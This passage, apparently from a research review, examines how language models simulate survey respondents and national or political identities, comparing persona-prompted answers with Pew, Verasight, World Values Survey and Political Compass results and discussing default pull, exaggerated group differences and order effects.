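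GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers also depended on the order of the facts in the prompt. Shor and colleagues took 200 respondents and shuffled each persona's traits 100 times, keeping the wording the same. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. On 13 of the 30 policies, the highest and lowest results were at least ten points apart. Most runs were much closer together, with standard deviations of about one to four points, and part of that spread may be random variation in the model's answers, which could be measured by repeating runs with the order fixed. Still, a researcher who uses only one order could mistake its effect for a shift in opinion.

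### Tests by two polling organizations

Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", personas that each represent one real person based on a profile of that person. Their September 2026 report compares the results with high-quality opinion polls. The twins' answers had large errors for Republicans and Black adults and exaggerated the differences between groups. Nearly all the twins gave the same answer to some questions, and results changed with the model.

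The twins exaggerate differences between groups and appear to vary less within each group than real respondents do, as they would if each twin gave its group's most common answer. The report compares the simulated answers only with real ones, not with the model's answers when it has no persona, so the errors for Republicans and Black adults are not evidence that the simulated answers shifted toward the model's defaults.

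Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of human respondents, has run a series of similar tests. It has a commercial interest in showing that simulated respondents fail. Pew Research Center, a nonprofit, also runs polls and has argued that polling means asking real people, even if AI gets better at imitating their answers. Both organizations chose the questions and built the simulations they judged, though neither interest makes the measurements wrong.

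*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports Verasight's first test, which compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 simulated ones. The average error for the whole population ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the older and much cheaper GPT-4o mini. For demographic groups, Morris reports an average error of 8 points, while a later Verasight summary of the same test reports 10, with errors of up to 30 points in the smallest groups. According to Futurism, a technology news site, GPT-4o mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump by 15 points.

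Verasight then tried to improve the simulations and widen the range of questions. For *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, it used GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and found that extra facts about respondents could make answers less accurate. It also asked more than 1,500 adults about coffee brands and hypothetical fall drinks, as Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* describes, and had GPT-5 answer the same questions. In December 2025, it invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions and put them to 2,000 adults. The simulated answers failed to reproduce the human ones on both political and non-political topics, according to *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*

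In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight reports a fourth test, for which it built the strongest simulation it could and again compared the results with its own survey data. The average error was 6.6 points for the whole sample and between 10.4 and 13.8 points within the parties. In every party, the simulated answers were closer to an even split than the real ones. Verasight concludes that digital twins can recover the broad partisan pattern on a few prominent political questions but fail on almost everything else.

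A simulation's errors about each party can cancel out in the national total. In a hypothetical country with two parties of equal size, 90% of one party and 10% of the other support a policy. A simulation that estimates 78% and 22% is off by 12 points for each party, but its national estimate of 50% is correct, so a pollster who checked only the national figure would miss the errors.

Elections are a tougher benchmark because the result comes after the prediction. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by an average of 8.3 points, with large misses weighted more heavily. Polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4. An 8.3-point error in the margin means an error of about four points in each candidate's share, so the simulated polls did fairly well despite being less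 accurate than the polling averages. As with GPT-3's simulated voters, though, this tests vote choice, which is easier to predict than opinion.

The table sets the main studies side by side.

| Study | Human benchmark | Personas compared with | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Pew surveys | People and default | Groups still far off, which fits default pull |
| Bisbee and colleagues | National Election Studies, 2016 and 2020 | People | Within-group narrowing, between-group exaggeration |
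| *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* | National Election Studies, 2020 | People and default | Within-group narrowing, and movement away from the default on abortion |
| Taday Morocho and colleagues | World Values Survey, US records | People and default | Little change in accuracy, direction unknown |
| Shor and colleagues | Cooperative Election Study, 2021 | People | Between-group exaggeration |
| Smith and colleagues | High-quality opinion polls | People | Between-group exaggeration, within-group narrowing |
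| Verasight, fourth test | Verasight survey | People | Parties pulled toward an even split |

### Exaggerated groups or groups pulled to the middle

The findings from Pew and Verasight seem to contradict each other. Verasight found a pull toward 50%, which should shrink the gaps between parties, but Pew found gaps between groups that were too wide. Both organizations used digital twins of American adults and tested them within about a year of each other.

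The kind of question probably explains part of it. The 30 policies in the Cooperative Election Study are mostly familiar partisan disputes, where Shor and colleagues found that models exaggerate party differences. A model can infer a lot from someone's party about their view of a border wall, but much less about their view of coffee or of a proposal that has barely been in the news. When it has little information, it may spread its answers more evenly. The same model could then exaggerate party differences on some questions and shrink them on others, and the average would depend on the mix of questions. The 15-point error on Trump's approval fits this account because it was an exaggeration on a familiar question, in one of Verasight's own tests. But that error concerned Black respondents, not a party, and involved a different model.

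The amount of detail in a persona seems a weaker explanation, at least in the simple form that more detail makes the simulated answers more accurate. Giving eight demographic facts had almost no effect in the World Values Survey test. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, combining answers from GPT-4's most detailed female personas matched women's views on abortion less accurately than a prompt that mentioned only sex, with a match rate of about 0.35 instead of 0.5. The combined answers were more varied, however, and the researchers suggest using the method for that reason.

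A person's own words may help more than a list of traits. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, a score of 85% means the twin matches 68% of that person's answers. Pew and Verasight both used individual profiles, so what those profiles contained could matter, but contrasting thin personas with rich ones wouldn't distinguish Pew's work from Verasight's.

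The choice of model clearly affects the size of the error, since Morris's range of 4 to 23 points came from different models simulating the same survey. It is less clear that the choice of model affects the direction of the error. Shor and colleagues placed models from many developers on their left–right scale, and the simulated parties were too far apart in nearly all of them. The model alone could explain the conflict only if Verasight had picked an unusual one.

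Another possible cause is how each organization converted the model's output into percentages. Wang and colleagues point out that this can affect how unanimous a group looks. On present evidence, question type and the handling of answers are the most likely causes. Testing this would require running one set of twins through both procedures on the same questions and scoring familiar partisan disputes separately from unfamiliar topics.

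Even Verasight's result, which looks the most like default pull, may have another cause. Uncertainty about partisans' views could also move a model's answers for both parties toward the middle. Running the model without a persona on questions where its default answers lean strongly to one side would help distinguish these explanations.

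## Country prompts and the World Values Survey

Few of the American studies report how a model answers without a persona. Studies of nationality usually do, because they test whether naming a country changes the model's default answers. In this method, called cultural prompting, researchers assign a nationality in a persona prompt and compare the model's answers with that country's survey results. Much of this work reduces each country's answers to two numbers to plot models and countries on one chart.

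### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The Inglehart–Welzel map plots countries on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, respect for authority and national pride, up to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include trust in strangers, tolerance of minorities and a say in public decisions. Protestant Europe is at the upper right, and most African and Islamic countries are at the lower left. The United States is much lower on the map than other rich countries because Americans are more religious and prouder of their nation.

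Ten survey indicators determine a country's position, five for each axis.

| Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|
| Importance of God | Trust in other people |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | Whether homosexuality is justifiable |
| National pride | Happiness |
| Whether more respect for authority would be good | Signing petitions |
| Qualities children should learn, such as obedience or independence | National priorities, such as order and stable prices or free speech and a say in government |

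Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, set out the usual calculation. The researcher codes each answer x as a number and standardizes it using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all human respondents:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture most of the variation in a set of answers, then gives each indicator two weights. A person's position is their two weighted sums, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. To place a model, the researcher puts its ten answers through the same calculation, using the means, standard deviations and weights from the human data.

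*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses a simpler version that weights every standardized answer on an axis equally. In its data, people rate the importance of God at 7.67 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.06. A model that answers 5 is (7.67 − 5) / 3.06 = 0.87 standard deviations toward the secular end. The vertical axis averages eight scores, four of them from the question about children, so this answer alone moves the model up by 0.11. The average country is 0.40 from the center of the paper's map. The two versions use different units, so their distances can't be compared with each other.

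### Five GPT models, 2020 to 2024

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of the map. The researchers compared five OpenAI models, released between May 2020 and May 2024 and all now long out of date, with 107 countries and territories. To find each model's default position, they told it that it was "an average human being" answering a survey. For cultural prompting, they added that this person was born in a particular country and lived there. They repeated each question with ten versions of the description, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the positions. They used only one version for GPT-3 because OpenAI withdrew the model before they had added the others.

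With no country in the prompt, all five models landed toward the self-expression end. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-3.5 Turbo to Sweden. GPT-4 was not very close to any country; the nearest was Australia, at 0.86. All four were farthest from Jordan. The models differed more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues suggest that the shared lean could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of OpenAI's American staff. But the nearest countries for three of the models were in northern Europe, so "Western" describes this default better than "American".

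"An average human being" is also an odd baseline. A model that took the phrase literally would try to place its answers in the middle of the map, but GPT-4o's answers were near Finland. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o misjudged what most people think or gave the same answers it would have given without the phrase.

Adding the country helped on average, and helped the newer models most.

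| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Share of distance closed | Countries improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

Later papers usually repeat the share of countries for which naming the country improved the answers, but that share doesn't measure the size of the improvement. Naming the country brought GPT-3 closer to four in five countries but reduced the distance by only an eighth. It reduced GPT-4o's distance by about a third, to 1.57, which is about the distance between GPT-4o's default answers and Uruguay's. For 31 of the 107 countries, naming the country didn't improve GPT-4o's answers or made them worse.

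### Jordan and Finland

Jordan shows cultural prompting at its best. Its surveyed position is in the traditional, survival-oriented part of the map, 4.10 from GPT-4o's default. When the prompt described an average person born and living in Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36. The share closed is

(4.10 − 0.36) / 4.10 = 91%

The remaining 9% of the distance may not reflect a pull toward the default, because a point 0.36 from Jordan could lie in any direction from it. The prompted position must still be at least 4.10 − 0.36 = 3.74 from the default, so naming the country moved the model nearly all the way to Jordan's position.

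For Finland, by contrast, the country prompt made GPT-4o less accurate. Its default responses were 0.20 from those of real Finns, while its simulated Finns were 2.43 away. The same happened with Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, where the default was within 0.6 of the real population and the simulated citizens were more than 2.2 away. A pull toward the default can't explain these errors, because the default was already close to the real responses.

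Exaggeration could explain the result for Finland, as the model may have made its Finns much more secular and trusting than real Finns. Durmus and colleagues found a similar error in 2023, when an early Anthropic model made its Russians far too disapproving of premarital sex. They warned that country prompts can move answers toward a population's views while drawing on stereotypes about it. However, Tao and colleagues report distances for Finland but not directions, so the simulated Finns could instead have moved back toward the middle of the map.

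The 35% average combines very different results. GPT-4o covered nearly all of the distance to some countries and moved away from others. Taiwan was 2.40 from the default but 3.94 from its simulated citizens, so the failures were not limited to countries that resembled the default.

### Frontier models in 2026

Daryani and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus on 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate what share of a country's adults would choose each answer, rather than giving it a persona. For the baseline, they described only "a population of adults". They ran each question ten times and averaged the estimates.

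| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.532 | 0.153 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.550 | 0.193 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.616 | 0.238 | 61% |

These shares are nearly twice those of the GPT-4 models. Some of the increase is probably real progress, but the task also changed from playing a citizen to forecasting a population. When Wedgwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 country personas, its answers moved only slightly closer to real ones, but their test scored single answers, which lowers the figure. We therefore can't tell from these two results how much of the gap comes from role-play.

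The models preserved most of the differences between countries. Daryani and colleagues compared how widely the 40 countries were spread along each axis in the models' estimates and in the survey. In five of the eight combinations of model and axis, the spread was not clearly narrower in the estimates. Claude was the main exception. On the axis from traditional to secular values, its estimates were only 65% as spread out as the survey results.

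Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The mean error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea were also among the five worst. Most of these places have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data does not obviously explain their high errors.

Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen also placed countries too far toward self-expression, the direction in which the old GPT models leaned. They overshot by 0.04 to 0.12 on average, which is small compared with the average country's distance of 0.40 from the center.

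### Change within countries

Daryani and colleagues tested whether models capture how countries change over time, using surveys from 1999 to 2023 and naming both the country and the year in the prompt. For the ten of 40 countries that had moved steadily in one direction, each model reproduced between 45% and 68% of the real movement. When the prompt named no year, the estimates best matched a survey on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Adding the year of the latest survey made almost no difference.

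Opinion in six countries had reversed direction between surveys, and only four of the 24 combinations of country and model reproduced both the reversal and at least half of the movement around it. For Jordan, one of the six, Gemini's path reversed at the right survey and covered 54% of the real distance, while GPT-5.5's continued in almost the same direction. An accurate position for Jordan today is therefore not evidence that a model has followed changes in Jordanian opinion.

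Outdated information about countries explains only some of the models' errors. Nearly all the countries moved toward secular and self-expression values in these years, so outdated information should lead models to place them too close to the traditional and survival ends. The three American models did place countries slightly too far toward tradition, by about 0.05. But the error toward self-expression is the opposite of what outdated information would produce. Lingering influence from the models' default values would explain it better.

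### Defaults of models from different countries

None of these studies measures the default answers of a late-2026 frontier model on the map. The baseline that Daryani and colleagues used comes closest. When the prompt named no country, the models' estimates were most similar to their estimates for Uruguay, Argentina, the United States, Taiwan and Singapore. The Netherlands and Germany were in the sample, but neither was among the five closest countries for any model. However, the models were estimating what unspecified adults think, not giving their own default answers, so this doesn't show that the northern European lean has gone.

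Eren and colleagues also found a lean toward self-expression values in five openly available models, including Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used Tao and colleagues' wording but replaced the country with one of 234 occupations, as in "an average human being working as an accountant". Most answers still fell on the self-expression side, with the densest cluster around Protestant Europe. Within that region, the answers for auditors, insurers and cybersecurity analysts were more secular and less self-expressive, those for pastors were more traditional, and those for police officers, judges and soldiers were nearer the middle. Hardly any occupation produced answers close to those of the African and Islamic countries.

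Most accountants and nurses don't live in Protestant Europe, so the models seem to fill in a missing nationality with a Western one. But the study has no survey answers from real accountants or nurses. People in professional jobs may be more secular and self-expressive than their compatriots, and the models may associate English prompts with respondents in rich countries. Eren and colleagues also label each occupation with its nearest cultural region. Auditors are labeled Confucian because their two scores are similar to that region's, which doesn't mean that the models treat auditors as Chinese.

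All five of those models are American. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison across countries, tests twenty models from the United States, China, Russia and France, many released in 2025. It replaces survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each offering two reasonable courses of action. In half of the scenarios, one option is more secular. In the other half, one is more emancipative, meaning it favors autonomy, equality or a say in decisions over obedience. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it chooses the more secular or emancipative option.

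Overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, so every model chose that end more than half the time. Scores did not group by the developer's country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every part of the test, while GPT-5 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, also American, were near the bottom on the emancipative scenarios. The Chinese models Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2 and Russia's YandexGPT fell between these American models when averaged over all the scenarios. Translating the scenarios into Russian shifted the scores of eleven models by only about 0.03 on average.

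A design flaw makes the shared lean less certain. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where Didenko and colleagues could identify it automatically, and they kept the order fixed. A model that preferred the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative. They report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have its sample size or results. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores, unless some models favor the second option more than others.

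A Chinese model doesn't necessarily simulate Chinese people well. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three small models how important God is in the lives of 63 personas, each with a country, sex, age group and education level. They collected 100 answers per persona and measured how far these were from real World Values Survey answers, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible error). They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which the latest wave of the survey doesn't cover. The table gives the results before any retraining.

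| Personas | Gemma3-12B (United States) | Qwen3-4B (China) | Bielik-11B (Poland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.293 | 0.348 | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 0.199 | 0.436 | 0.173 |
| Slovak | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.249 |

No model was closest to its own country, and the answers that Qwen, the Chinese model, gave for Chinese personas were the worst in the table. About 52% of real Chinese respondents chose 1, the least religious answer, and the average was 2.8. Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8, whatever the persona's country.

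Gemma did respond to the persona's country, although Czolgowski and Iyasele say that it, too, answered 7 for nearly everyone. The distance is at least the difference between the two averages divided by 9, so a constant 7 for the Chinese personas would give a distance of at least (7 − 2.8) / 9 = 0.47. Gemma's distance was 0.199, so it must have given much lower answers for China.

Qwen's answers look like a default that the persona failed to shift, although the study has no run without a persona to confirm this. If so, the default is not secular, since an answer of 7 or 8 is close to 7.67, the average human answer across the countries in Daryani and colleagues' data. This is one question and a very small model, but it's a reason not to assume that every persistent answer is Western and liberal.

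### What could distort a model's position

Tao and colleagues used ten descriptions to guard against odd wording and found that none had a systematic effect. But the descriptions are near-synonyms, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a full test. Larger changes, such as giving the model a different role, matter more. In GYROval, the average score was 0.57 when the model acted on a user's behalf and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behavior. The effect varied greatly between models. On the emancipative scenarios, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring roles was 0.07 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.46 for the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max.

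The order of the answer options can also affect which one a model chooses. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92% of the time. Averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the problem. Didenko and colleagues also cite a more basic objection from Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement such as "I am outgoing" tend to disagree with its opposite, and human scores for the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. In the models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. Much of what looked like personality in the models was a tendency to agree with both kinds of statement.

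A model's answering habits could also look like values on the map. A model that avoids strong answers would appear secular, because most people in the world lean toward the traditional side on the relevant questions. Relative to the human averages from Daryani and colleagues, an answer of 5 out of 10 on God is 0.87 standard deviations toward the secular end, a 5 on abortion is 0.63, "don't mind" on respect for authority is 0.62, and "quite proud" of one's country is 0.61. The effect is weaker on the survival versus self-expression axis, where a 5 on homosexuality is 0.44 toward self-expression and "rather happy" is 0.15 toward survival. Caution is therefore a poor explanation for the self-expression lean that all five GPT models shared.

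Asking for one "average" citizen can also distort a country's position, because that position is an average over people who disagree, while a single simulated person has to choose one answer. The question on trust has only two answers, so an "average" Finn who trusts people is scored like a country where everyone does. With the equal weights that Daryani and colleagues use, switching answers moves a model 0.45 along the self-expression axis, more than the average country's distance from the center. Some of the error in GPT-4o's simulated Finns could therefore come from this forced choice rather than from a stereotype about Finland. Daryani and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for the share of people choosing each answer.

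National averages hide disagreement in the human data as well. In the American survey, 39% of people rated the importance of God in their lives at 10, while another cluster rated it at 1, and the average was 6.7. Gemma usually answered 7 for American personas, which is almost exactly right on the map. But its error was 0.293 when compared with the full distribution of American answers. A test that uses only national averages can't detect that a model's answers vary less than those of the group it is simulating.

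Didenko and colleagues defend survey-based tests. They accept that scores depend on the set-up but argue that the ranking of models is more stable. They measure this stability with a coefficient that equals 1 when the ranking is the same in every role and averages 0.25 when the rankings in the four roles are random. It was 0.74 for the emancipative scenarios and 0.51 for the secular ones, both well above chance, although some models in the middle of the ranking moved by 9 to 14 places out of 20. Didenko and colleagues also cite researchers who found that models reproduce the human pattern of relations among values under some prompts, and others who checked models' answers against evidence from outside the questionnaire.

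In defense of the format, Daryani and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which models estimated the distribution of answers to World Values Survey questions. Rewording the prompts hardly changed the estimates, with correlations above 0.96. Another defense is that the human survey has similar problems, since its questions may not mean the same thing in every country. Welzel, one of the map's creators, argues that critics overstate how much this matters for comparing countries.

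A fixed habit, such as caution or a preference for the second option, could produce a model's default position, so the objections apply most strongly there. They apply less to large shifts that occur when only the country's name changes, such as GPT-4o's move from near Finland to within 0.36 of Jordan, which no fixed habit would produce. But any error in measuring the default also distorts an estimate of default pull.

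## Political orientation tests under assigned identities

Researchers have also measured the political orientation of language models with questionnaires made for the public. The most common is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements. Two of them, in paraphrase, are that the law must regulate companies because they won't protect the environment by choice, and that good parents sometimes need to smack their children. Respondents can strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each statement, with no neutral option.

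A weighted sum of the answers gives two scores between −10 and 10. The economic score runs from left to right and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian, so someone with two negative scores is a left-libertarian. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* that the test has no basis in political or psychological theory. None of the persona studies below compares its personas' compass scores with those of matching real people, so they can show how far a persona moves a model from its default, but not whether it moves the model far enough to match the real group.

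### Scores without a persona

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 assistants, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. The models, all now outdated, averaged −3.69 on the Political Compass's economic axis and −4.19 on its social axis. Most of the other tests also put them left of center. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrists for reasons Rozado couldn't identify.

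Five base models scored close to the center, about where random answers would put them. This might suggest that post-training creates the lean, but Rozado considers the result inconclusive because base models often answer incoherently. On average, 42% of their replies contained no usable answer, compared with 11% for the assistants. When Rozado checked a sample of the base models' replies by hand, the automated classifier had read only 56% of them the same way. Random answers also hide any lean that exists. If a share r of a model's answers is random, and random answers average out to zero, then

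measured score = (1 − r) × score of the coherent answers

A model whose coherent answers score −4 would score only −1 if three-quarters of its answers were random.

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) added three measures based on free text: whether a model's phrases resembled those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, the slant of its policy recommendations, and how favorably it wrote about public figures. Assistants leaned left on all three and on the political tests. Base models again scored near the center on the tests but leaned slightly left in free text, so some of the lean may exist before post-training. Rozado adds that incoherent writing could have weakened these measurements too.

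A modest amount of further training can shift a model's default political orientation. In the 2024 study, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on about seven million tokens of mostly left-leaning or right-leaning writing moved it to the corresponding side of the compass.

Models from 2025 still leaned left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, which tested frontier models on 2,500 political statements. All of them scored left of center, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. Users in a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors also overwhelmingly perceived a left lean in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral.

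### Developers' own tests

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political slant. Both tests score how a model handles political conversations and do not assign it a position on the political spectrum.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimates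 that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and compares the replies. The news report *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* lists its even-handedness scores as 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Claude models did the grading. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5's grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

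Each company designed a test that its own newest model did well on. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). The high scores are also compatible with Promptfoo's result, because a model can explain both sides of a tax debate equally well and still choose the left-wing answer whenever it has to pick one on a quiz.

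### 200,000 personas on the compass

In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) gave the test to four small, openly available models while assigning them 200,000 different identities. These came from PersonaHub, a collection of short character descriptions written by language models, such as a retired Olympic luge athlete or a Brazilian parent who likes shows with strong heroines. Most personas scored in the left-libertarian quadrant.

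Default pull is a possible explanation for this clustering, but it doesn't fit the details well. A pull toward each model's default should have produced clusters that differed from model to model. Instead, the personas were spread over the compass in much the same way in different models, and their positions did not line up with the models' own defaults. The characters may themselves suggest left-libertarian views. PersonaHub isn't a sample of any population, so there is no way to know where its characters would score if they were real.

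In a larger study, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the same descriptions and tested seven models, three of them with 70 billion parameters or more. Each model took the test three times as each character: with the description alone, with "right leaning authoritarian" added, and with "left leaning libertarian" added. With 200,000 characters and 62 test items, that makes just over 260 million answers.

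The researchers divided the compass into a grid and counted the share of cells that at least one unlabeled persona reached. They then measured how far each label moved the average persona. In the table, positive shifts are toward the right or authoritarian end.

| Model | Compass reached, no label | Right-authoritarian label, economic / social | Left-libertarian label, economic / social |
|---|---|---|---|
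| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | +1.59 / +1.36 | +2.83 / −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | 17% | +1.82 / +1.83 | +1.12 / −1.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | +1.42 / +2.66 | +0.68 / −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | +4.52 / +3.71 | −0.74 / −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37% | +5.55 / +6.88 | −1.77 / −2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | +5.20 / +6.87 | −0.90 / −1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | +4.67 / +7.18 | −1.02 / −1.90 |

Larger models' personas covered more of the political compass, but a single outlying persona is enough to count a cell as covered. The average persona in Llama-3.1-70B was 1.45 from the center of its group, slightly closer than the 1.52 in the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger Llama therefore produced more outliers without spreading its typical personas further apart. The larger Qwen model produced more outliers and also spread its typical personas, with the average distance rising from 0.76 to 1.28.

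Some of the shifts are no bigger than the effect of rewording the instructions. Rewording moved Mistral's average social score by a mean of 1.51 points, more than the left-libertarian label did. It moved Llama-3.1-70B's score by only 0.54, compared with 7.18 for the right-authoritarian label. The large models' rightward shifts are therefore reliable, but shifts of about a point in the small models deserve little weight. A check on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 100 personas showed the same pattern, with the right-authoritarian label moving the model visibly further.

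### Why the labels move models further right than left

All seven models moved in the intended direction under the right-authoritarian label, usually by more than they moved under the left-libertarian one. A model that starts on the left has more room to move right than left, so this difference is not enough to conclude that models resist becoming more left-wing or are especially easy to push to the right.

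Weber and colleagues gave the original 2023 version of GPT-4 the test 100 times with no role and 100 times in each of four political roles. Its default score was −5.40 on the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10. It scored 3.06 as an authoritarian right-winger, a move of 8.46 points, and −6.11 as a left-libertarian, a move of 0.71. The first move covered 55% of the 15.40 points between the default and the right-hand edge, while the second covered 15% of the 4.60 points to the left-hand edge. Limited room on the left therefore explains only part of the asymmetry.

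The edge is also a poor target because the model is asked to play a left-libertarian, not the most extreme one possible. Suppose, for illustration, that real people who fit the two roles averaged −7 and 7 on the economic axis. GPT-4's left-wing persona would then miss its target by 0.89 and its right-wing persona by 3.94. But as a share of the distance each persona had to move, the miss (its default pull) would be 0.56 for the left-wing persona and 0.32 for the right-wing one. If the real averages were −6 and 3, both personas would be almost exactly right. Without human scores, the size of a shift can't show which role a model adopts less fully.

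Across all roles, GPT-4 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" only 3% of the time. This narrowed its range further, as it would have kept GPT-4 from extreme scores in any role.

GPT-4 scored in the correct quadrant in all four roles. GPT-3.5 missed two, based on its average scores, although Weber and colleagues count three. It scored as libertarian in the authoritarian left role and as authoritarian in the libertarian right role. GPT-3.5 apparently associated "left" with "libertarian" and "right" with "authoritarian", so it struggled with roles that paired them the other way.

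### Small models that moved the wrong way

Limited room on the scale can explain a small shift, but not a shift in the opposite direction from the label. In the larger study by Bernardelle and colleagues, the left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on the economic axis. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right under this label than under the right-authoritarian one.

The word "libertarian" may be responsible. In American politics, it usually describes someone who favors free markets and low taxes, and a small model could give that meaning more weight than the words "left leaning" before it. All four small models moved toward the libertarian end of the social axis, which fits this explanation. The large models moved in the intended direction on both axes. If this explanation is right, the small models misread the label rather than resisting it.

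Even this is uncertain. The pilot used the same four small models and the same collection of characters, but its economic shifts under the left-libertarian label all had the opposite sign.

| Model | Economic shift in the pilot | Economic shift in the larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr-7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |

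Between the two studies, the researchers cleaned the descriptions, changed "left libertarian" to "left leaning libertarian", and used software that limited replies to the four permitted answers. Any of these changes could have affected the results, so the reversed shifts are better evidence of unstable economic scores in small models than of a settled political preference. The right-authoritarian label, by contrast, moved all four models in the intended direction on both axes in both studies.

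### Hints and labels

An identity can affect a model's political answers even if it includes no political position. Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the unlabeled characters into 15 themes and compared each theme with the model's average persona. History personas tended to be further left on economics and business personas further right. Characters in the political theme moved toward opposite extremes.

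The differences were concentrated in a few statements, mostly economic ones. History personas agreed more that land shouldn't be bought and sold, and that it is sad to see drinking water turned into a branded product. Business personas agreed less with both. A historian's identity seems to matter mainly where the model connects history with the issue. But some descriptions also name a political position, such as "a socialist historian from Oxford", so comparing themes does not isolate the effect of occupation.

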